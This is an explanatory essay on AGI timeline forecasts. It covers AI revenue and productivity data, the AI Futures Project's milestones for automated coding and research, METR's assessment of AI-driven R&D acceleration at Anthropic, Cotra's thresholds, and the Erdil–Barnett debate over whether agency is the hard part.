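Customers are paying a great deal for AI. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. According to Axios, a widely reported figure of $70 billion from September was higher because it counted sales through partners in full. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

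The effect on the wider economy is harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already doing most paid work, productivity would almost certainly be growing much faster. But AI might be capable of more than firms yet use it for. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy.

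An AI company can earn high revenue from either a supervised tool or an autonomous worker. If a firm has ten analysts who each cost $100,000 a year and produce equal amounts of work, an AI tool that makes every analyst 10% more productive is worth about $100,000 a year to the firm. An agent that does one analyst's entire job without supervision is worth the same, so the AI company could charge the same price for both.

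The firm's productivity would also look almost identical, so national statistics could not show whether it had used the tool or the agent. Output per person rises by 10% if ten people with the tool do the work of 11, and by 11% if nine people and the agent do the work of ten.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. It can understate that work, because OpenAI's $50 billion equals only about 1.7% of the $3 trillion that people in GDPval's occupations earn, but could correspond to $1 trillion of wages if AI cost a twentieth as much as the people it replaced. Revenue can also overstate AI's work, because developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface pay for the text the models process, whether or not the result is any good. If an agent fails five times before a person takes over, OpenAI earns more than if the agent had succeeded at the first attempt.

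Forecasters who use revenue to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability therefore need separate evidence about autonomy, such as OpenAI's count of tasks finished without intervention. A firm could also leave some of its agents' work unsupervised for a month, as a small-scale test of Cotra's question about what would happen to output without the people.

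## Forecasts in which AI research is automated before the rest of the economy

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the most detailed forecasts in which AI takes over AI research before most other paid work. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and the others' ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

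The group then forecast dates several years later, but during 2026 it moved them earlier again. In November it concluded that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 after all.

### From coding to all white-collar work

The forecasts cover three milestones. The first is an Automated Coder (AC), a coding AI that a leading AI company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also has what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company would rather rely on SARs alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

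The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the simulation behind the forecasts, gives these milestones exact thresholds. An AC must match the output of all the company's coders working without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large tech company. It doesn't have to do all these jobs at once, because there may not be enough chips.

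Like Cotra's parity threshold, AC and SAR compare AI working without people to people working without AI. A company could therefore have an AC and still employ engineers who corrected it every day, because the engineers and the AC might do better together than either would alone. An AC still needs considerable autonomy, because if the engineers left, it would have to code as fast as they once did without AI.

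TED-AI is a higher standard than economic AGI, which only has to compete with ordinary workers, but TED-AI leaves out physical work. It also measures what AI could do after some preparation, and firms might take much longer to adopt that AI.

Coding is automated first because agents are unusually good at it and AI companies need a lot of it. An AC would then let a company run experiments faster, including experiments on how to give AI better research taste. A SAR could then work on whatever AI still lacked for other jobs. Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that AI would still lack the ability to learn on the job or from few examples, but he isn't sure that AI research requires either. An AI company could instead update its agents often, keep long written records for them and train them on the experience of every copy in use. If that is enough for research but not for most jobs, automated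 researchers might remove the constraint that holds back the other jobs.

The model doesn't test whether this order is right. It simulates how good AI becomes at AI research, then converts the result into general ability by a method the group calls "very rough", so its dates for TED-AI are less well supported than its dates for AC and SAR.

### Turning a time horizon into a date

The original model used METR's time horizons to forecast when the AC would arrive. The forecaster guesses how long a task an AI must complete at 80% reliability to qualify as an AC, then calculates when METR's trend will reach that length. Suppose today's best agents have an 80% horizon of six hours, slightly above the 5.4 hours that METR's curve implies for a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If the required length is one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about 8.4 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that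 takes 30 months, so the AC would arrive in mid-2029.

This table shows the effect of changing the required horizon. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 6 hours | Months at a constant pace | Months at an accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 4.8 | 17 | 14 |
| One year | 8.4 | 30 | 21 |
| Three years | 10.0 | 36 | 23 |
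| 100 years | 15.0 | 54 | 29 |

Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The change removes only 1.6 doublings, which take less than six months at the constant pace.

The required success rate matters more. Requiring 99% instead of 80% on year-long tasks would add about 19 months with METR's curve, and between 16 and 27 months with the other curves for how errors build up. But a company might not need 99% reliability from an AC. If it could detect failures cheaply, it could run several attempts and still prefer the AI to its engineers.

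At the accelerating pace, the required horizon hardly matters, because even an infinite number of doublings would take only 36 months. The AI Futures Project favors this kind of "superexponential" trend. It expects AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length, which would mean an infinite horizon. In the December 2025 model, switching from a superexponential to a constant rate delayed the AC in Kokotajlo's forecast by five years, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the model gave 2030. So two people could agree on every time horizon METR has measured and still disagree by years about when the AC will arrive, because they expect differently shaped trends.

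The full model converts the required horizon into effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI. Slower growth in chips or hiring delays the AC, while help from AI brings it forward. The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of dates.

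An AC might not need a horizon anywhere near a year if long projects are collections of shorter tasks. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra raises the possibility that once agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide larger projects among other agents, so that AI could make progress on projects of any size. An 80-hour horizon is less than four doublings from a six-hour one, or about 13 months away. But Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

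Kokotajlo makes the related argument that an AC may only need to handle tasks long enough for its horizon to start growing faster than the length of the tasks it has to do. His colleague Eli Lifland, who describes this argument in a comparison of their inputs for the AI Futures Project, says he doesn't fully understand it and suspects that much of their remaining disagreement comes from intuition.

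### Coding uplift and revenue

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. Nobody could say what horizon an AC needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagreed strongly about the shape of the trend.

The method they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift an AC would provide and *d* the doubling time in months, then:

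months until AC = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

An advantage of this method is that the threshold matters less. Using the full model's median uplift at AC, which is 32, instead of 20 would delay AC by less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower end of a METR study's results, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and using it would move AC to spring 2030. Using 4, the average uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in April, would move AC to September 2027.

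Uplift is also hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people often overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth is real unless the exaggeration has been increasing. The exaggeration might well have increased, since employees' enthusiasm could have grown along with the models' abilities.

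The other new method relates the leading AI company's revenue to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC, then find when the trend reaches that amount. That revenue is hard to guess because a useful tool that needs supervision can earn as much as an autonomous worker.

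All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. The agreement would have been stronger evidence if separate teams had chosen the inputs.

### Forecasts from January to August 2026

The original *AI 2027* model predicted fully automated coding in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The December 2025 model moved Lifland's result to late 2031. Most of the delay came from changes to the model. For example, the old version left out the computing power needed to run experiments and overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

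New evidence then brought the dates forward. These are the forecasters' medians for the AC, after adjusting the model's output for factors it leaves out:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | no forecast | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | no forecast | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The August ranges were still wide. Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

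In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in chips and staff slowed. By August, they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

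### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

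The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

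Unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. Outsiders who follow only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration late.

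METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR disclosed that it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence as a whole, because much of the redacted part had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which matter most for forecasts of automated research.

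The assessment is still better evidence than employees' reports of their own productivity, because it includes what happened to the models. But it covers one company, and most of its tasks have clear answers. Google reported in October that AI hadn't significantly accelerated its own research.

### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. They had not expected so large an acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of one this large by November. The acceleration put this aspect of AI progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

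All the forecasters now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more. In August, his median for an AC was January 2030. Any SAR must also qualify as an AC, so his expected date for fully automated coding must have moved at least two years earlier in three months.

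They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic reports for its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
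| Use researcher Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves its own software | 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. The simulations behind the February date may also be unreliable. If the model gave today's acceleration a very low probability, the few simulations that match it may be unusual in other ways, or the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the expected date moved later.

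If METR's lower estimates are right, the news is much less dramatic. They put progress at 1.4 times its previous speed and attribute 80% of the increase to AI, which makes AI's contribution a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for this year. The revision therefore depends heavily on evidence from Anthropic's own models, and readers who can't see the redacted part have good reason to change their forecasts by less than the group did.

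The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which could turn out to be wrong. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a much slower pace. If AI companies or governments agreed to either and no SAR appeared in 2027, that would not show that the forecast had been wrong about the technology.

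### Cotra's dates

Cotra also expects automated research to come well before a fully automated economy. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. That same month, she suggested in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) that AI could plausibly survive and multiply without people within five to ten years. By March, she thought that progress in software had made her 10% estimate more reasonable, but that full automation was much more likely within three to five years.

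In another Planned Obsolescence post that year, she gave approximate dates for her thresholds. She thought AI research was already close to adequacy, the point at which it could continue without people, and expected it to get there within a couple of years. She expected parity to take perhaps another couple of years, and supremacy, when people only get in the way, up to one more year. Counting from 2026, the three thresholds would fall around 2028, 2030 and 2031.

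AI production would follow. Cotra expects the AI produced by automated research to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's models need. Reaching the production thresholds would then mainly require building enough robots and using AI in enough places.

METR's assessment made Cotra consider much earlier dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would bring research supremacy forward by about four years. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

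### Judgment and compute as limits on research

Cotra's reasoning also shows how far computing power already limits AI research. AI models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. To double the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, researchers would have to improve them two to three times as fast. They need both labor and computing power for experiments to do this. If the two matter equally, then:

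speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labor. Cotra estimates a labor uplift of about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

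By the same formula, making algorithmic progress ten times as fast would take a hundred times as much labor. A company with limitless automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the researchers might choose better experiments or find ways to run them with less computing power.

A tenfold uplift requires AI to speed up almost all of a researcher's work. If a tenth of the work still went at the old speed, the overall uplift could reach ten only if AI did the rest instantly. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, unless the interventions were very brief or Anthropic's agents are much better. Kwa (2026) gives a lower estimate, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter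 of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before.

Poor judgment could be a harder limit than slow coding. Cotra cited research judgment and creativity as reasons to doubt that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. Progress in software engineering (SWE) has been most striking on massive tasks that are easy to verify. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats tasks that need new ideas separately from those that don't. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, which also suggests that judgment lags behind coding.

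However, Halstead mentioned preliminary results in the August update in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, whereas the hardest research decisions often can't be verified for months. Even after spending half a year on the wrong idea, a lab may not learn which idea was right.

The AI Futures Project's own model also allows for a slowdown. Once AI has fully automated research, better research taste speeds up the work that improves taste further. With better taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the December 2025 model's median case, but less time than the last in 38% of simulations. The full model adds a growing supply of chips, so progress can accelerate even when better taste alone wouldn't make it do so.

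### From automated research to other work

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, doubts that success in coding will lead directly to automated research and then to a transformed economy. He wrote before METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project had reported that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but Newman argued that the most important component of that progress, how much AI speeds up AI research, was much further behind, at 17%.

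Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that Newman had misread the figure, and he corrected his article. They said it was low mainly because they now thought AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than *AI 2027* assumed. The speed-up had since grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. METR's assessment has since weakened this objection further, because AI's contribution to research now appears to be ahead of the scenario.

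Newman's doubts about the rest of the economy have held up better. He pointed out that businesses have trouble fitting AI into their work. Lifland thought the extraordinary growth in AI companies' revenue should far outweigh such anecdotes. Newman agreed that the revenue, then about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, was very high for such a young technology. But he thought it was very low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores implied, which would fit with AI having uneven abilities and businesses being slow to integrate it.

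They also disagree about what automating coding would lead to. When Newman asked whether full automation of AI research also requires "softer" skills, Lifland answered that everyone agrees it does. In his view, the dispute is over whether an AI that can do all the coding would quickly help to automate the remaining skills, or would already be nearly good enough at them. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, including Newman, found a similar split. Some observers expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

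A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) might still lack the information it needs to do other jobs. AI researchers can run thousands of experiments in a data center and score them automatically. But learning how a hospital schedules its operations requires access to the hospital, and finding out whether a new schedule works might take six months, however fast the AI runs. One of Newman's readers objected that *AI 2027* jumps from good benchmark results to AI doing most white-collar work without explaining how AI would handle the tedious, irregular parts of people's jobs.

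A SAR could improve AI's ability to learn so much that AI would need only a few weeks of learning in each workplace. TED-AI's three months of preparation allow for some learning of this kind, so the gap between a SAR and TED-AI could be short. METR's assessment provides little evidence that it would be, because faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show how quickly AI would learn poorly specified ones. The forecasters' 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore relies much more on judgment than their date for a SAR does.

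The automation of physical work is even harder to predict from progress in research. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra thinks AI that can sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never arrive. Epoch AI also questions the order of the earlier steps, because it expects AI to take many other remote jobs before research jobs.

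## The Epoch AI debate over whether agency is the hard part

Epoch AI's prediction that AI will take other remote jobs before research jobs comes from two of its former researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Both thought that AI lacked agency, the ability to carry out a plan competently and adapt it when circumstances change. They also thought that research needs agency as much as ordinary work does, but they disagreed about how long AI would take to acquire it. Their podcast debate, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, came out on March 28, 2025.

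Erdil and Barnett counted the economy as transformed once growth exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. The US economy was then growing by 2% to 2.5% a year. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15, which put them near the two extremes at Epoch AI. Even Erdil expected far more from AI than most economists did. He thought it might make output 5% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, whereas the economist Daron Acemoğlu had estimated a gain of 0.5% to 0.6% over ten years.

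Growth of 5% would probably come later than economic AGI, because firms have to adopt AI before it can speed up growth. Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job, which is closer to economic AGI, was about 30 years. Barnett also separated ability from growth, and was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would raise growth to 30% a year.

### Fast progress in mathematics, slow progress in agency

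Erdil observed that in five years AI had gone from programming worse than almost any human programmer to ranking among the best in programming contests. Its ability to act on what it knew had improved much less. Claude, for example, needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the game Pokémon Red, even though it had read enough walkthroughs to give directions to a human player who got stuck. When models went through a wrong door in a game, they often concluded that the game was broken instead of correcting their own picture of the layout.

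Barnett had seen the same thing with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. It got stuck in loops on pages where a chatbot could probably have told him which button to press.

Erdil considered agency far more important to the economy than mathematics, because few people earn their living as mathematicians and science has many other bottlenecks. AI had become very strong at mathematics well before November 2026 without any visible jump in US productivity, which fits this view. That month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Depending on how much of their mathematics is new, these solutions may count against Erdil's narrower claim that models could piece together known results but couldn't come up with original concepts.

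His main objection to short timelines was that agency had no clear, rapid trend to extrapolate. He instead used a rough prior based on how much computation evolution might have needed, and gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by 2030. This kind of reasoning can produce very different dates. Epoch AI recounts that in 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the historical growth of computer chips and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

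The trend that was missing at the time of the debate now exists for software. METR's time horizons have since grown from one hour to as much as 27 hours. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers messier work, the best score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, agents would complete half the projects by about March 2027, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend.

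Neither measure covers agency in general. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of benchmarks to anticipate job automation "fundamentally flawed". Other researchers have put AI in charge of simulated vending machines, and of a real cafe and shop where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls these experiments the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy work. It also lists the nature of that gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

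### Moravec's paradox

Erdil explained the slow progress in agency with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do well at formal reasoning, which is hard for people, but badly at perception and movement, which are easy for people. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that perception and movement would be harder for engineers to reproduce because they had evolved over a much longer time.

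*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that an evolutionarily old skill is hard to automate only if it also helped animals survive and reproduce. Communication is old, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage if others are bad at it, and computers now exchange information much faster than people do.

Erdil also uses the paradox to predict which skills AI will find hard. People should differ little in skills that evolution has pushed close to their limit. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. In chess, computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective computing power to play like a world champion as to play like an ordinary club player. We notice the skills that vary and test for them in job interviews, but take for granted the common sense that nearly everyone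 has. Erdil therefore expected common sense to be one of the last things AI would learn.

The evidence for the paradox is thin because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but AI researchers have little interest in either kind of task. If they consider only the tasks that interest them, the tasks that are hard for people will seem easy for computers, and vice versa. Until computer vision improved dramatically around 2012, it was a standard example of a skill that AI would struggle to learn. The central ideas behind that breakthrough had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book.

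The paradox is even harder to apply to agency, because agency includes several skills. One is noticing a mistake such as walking through the wrong door, which almost everyone can do. Another is running a large organization, which is new in evolutionary terms and which some people do far better than others, so Erdil's own test suggests that AI should learn it early. He did list substantial parts of senior management among the work that AI would take over sooner, although he expected a shortage of training data and thought people would keep the jobs for social and legal reasons. The paradox is therefore a reason to expect lapses of common sense, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to be slow to learn to manage a six-month project.

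### Two puzzles about files

Erdil illustrated these lapses with two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who explores the limits of language models. In each, a model can type commands to list and open files, and every file it opens costs $1.

In the first puzzle, the model starts with about $10 and has to find a password while spending as little as possible. The password is in one of several numbered files (Erdil wasn't sure whether there were 10 or 16), and the rest are empty. The model also learns that if a file is empty, all files with lower numbers are empty too.

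The password can't be in file 7, for example, because file 8 would then be empty, and the rule would make file 7 empty as well. The same reasoning excludes every file except the last, so the model should open file 10 immediately and finish with $9. Erdil reported that even reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, opened files at random until they reached the last one. Opening files at random without using the rule costs $5.50 on average. A model that used the rule to eliminate files after each empty one, but didn't work out from the start that the password must be in file 10, would spend about $2.93.

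In the second puzzle, the password is in a random file and is worth $3. Finding it costs $5.50 on average, for an expected loss of $2.50. Opening one file and then giving up loses 70 cents on average. The best choice is to open no files, but the models usually started searching. But learning never to search wouldn't solve every version of this puzzle. A model that had already opened six empty files should continue, because finding the password among the remaining four would cost only $2.50 on average.

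These mistakes matter for autonomy because a supervisor could have prevented them by telling the model the tasks weren't worth doing, but an agent working alone has to notice that itself.

The puzzles are also very short, so Erdil concluded that a poor memory can't explain the failures. Barnett thought the most important constraint on AI's economic value was its inability to keep track of a situation over a long time, because most jobs require background knowledge that workers build up over time. Both thought fixing this problem alone could be worth a huge amount (Erdil suggested trillions of dollars a year), but neither expected it to cause explosive growth. If Erdil is right that common sense is a separate problem, an agent with a perfect memory could still waste a month on something pointless.

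Barnett expected AI to solve this kind of puzzle within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer. Today's best models might solve both of Fraser's puzzles, but that would prove little, because Erdil had already predicted that developers might fix failures on individual puzzles and that new puzzles, no harder for people, would replace them. His example was the AI researcher Yann LeCun's questions about what happens when someone moves an object resting on another. Models got better at answering them, but the economic transformation that human-level common sense should bring didn't follow.

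This argument is hard to refute because critics can always look for another failure. Erdil's fairer test was whether models could learn to play unfamiliar Pokémon games that have no walkthroughs.

Some failures of common sense, such as the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs, have been easy to fix. This supports Barnett's view that developers can fix such faults, although the model still needed someone to tell it to look.

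### How many abilities are missing

Barnett accepted most of Erdil's examples but still expected much faster progress. AI had mastered games in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and it was now mastering mathematics and reasoning. He argued that if only three or four such abilities remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace.

Erdil replied that those three advances had required about a billionfold increase in computing power. He expected only another thousandfold increase by 2030, enough for perhaps one more ability, after which growth in computing power would slow. He also doubted that agency would be the next ability. He thought genuine skill with images and sound, or with very long texts, might come first.

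Neither of them turned this exchange into dates, but it is easy to do. This table assumes that each missing ability takes three orders of magnitude of computing power:

| Missing abilities | Years at a constant pace | Years if the pace halves after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 |

Barnett's range follows if AI lacks two or three abilities and gains them at a constant pace, while Erdil's 35 years follows if it lacks four and progress slows. A difference of one or two abilities, which nobody knows how to count, could therefore make their medians differ by a factor of about three. Erdil thought forecasters usually undercount the missing abilities, because each advance reveals weaknesses that more serious ones had hidden. Someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two problems remained.

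Barnett questioned whether AI's small economic effect so far was much evidence about the number. He suggested that a worker might need all of these abilities at once, in which case AI would be worth relatively little until it gained the last one and a great deal afterwards. Erdil agreed that this was possible.

Barnett also disputed the idea that developers were merely patching individual weaknesses. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating experts in about a year, and similar gains kept occurring on other tests. Before language models existed, he would not have expected a system trained on text to hold an in-depth conversation on a subject it had never seen discussed. Their ability to do so is evidence of transfer learning, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Greater transfer reduces the training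 needed for each new kind of work.

The obstacle to agency may be a lack of data. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that records of models making and following plans, if they ran to trillions of words, could easily be enough to fix the problem, but nobody had such records. Barnett suggested training models on recordings of people at work until the models could sometimes succeed, then using reinforcement learning to build on the successes. Erdil said this was probably the most promising approach he could see. Agents' uneven progress since then suggests that the approach works best where software can check whether a task was done correctly.

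### Erdil's revised date

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published a month after the debate, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He had told Barnett 30 years. That same month, Dwarkesh Patel released a podcast interview with him whose first chapter was called "AGI will take another 3 decades". Such large differences within weeks suggest that these figures express a general expectation of decades and that the exact numbers mean little.

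The 20-year estimate was based partly on the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. Erdil estimated that remote-capable jobs worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year, and assumed that AI would have automated them by the time Nvidia's revenue reached that amount. If that revenue kept growing at its average rate, this would take seven or eight years. But Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth rate was falling. Erdil therefore thought it more plausible that the growth rate would drop by about 30% each time revenue doubled. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but its growth slowed tenfold after 2000.

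Nvidia's revenue has since grown much faster than that steady rate. In November 2026, Xinhua reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier. Annualized revenue therefore rose by an average of $58 billion per quarter. It would have to double another 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion, which would happen in 2032 if it kept doubling every year. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% with each doubling, reaching $20 trillion would take about 14 years. Erdil's own method therefore now gives a date around 2040, about five years before his median. But Nvidia's sales reflect what its customers hope AI will do as well as what it already does.

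Erdil's other argument for a 20-year timeline was that AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips together had about as much computing power as four million brains. He also expected AI agents to be slow and expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks that require agency. If he is right, agents might be able to do most remote work before they are cheap enough to compete with people, which would delay economic AGI.

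Neither man appears to have published a new date in 2026. According to Fortune, both went to work for Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Erdil's forecast of several decades would hardly help such a company attract investors, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain it.

### Why research might come late

Erdil and Barnett agreed that Dario Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data center" was misleading. They thought the "geniuses" would have little effect until AI was also doing ordinary work throughout the economy. In its written version of the argument, Epoch AI makes separate claims about which kind of automation would create more value and which would come first.

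They estimate that research and development (R&D) caused only about 20% of the growth in US labor productivity between 1988 and 2022. Investment in equipment and buildings explains about half, and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. By their figures, doubling the amount of labor in the economy would raise output by about 50%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. Even an influential model that attributes all productivity growth beyond capital investment to R&D implies that doubling R&D would raise output by only about 23%.

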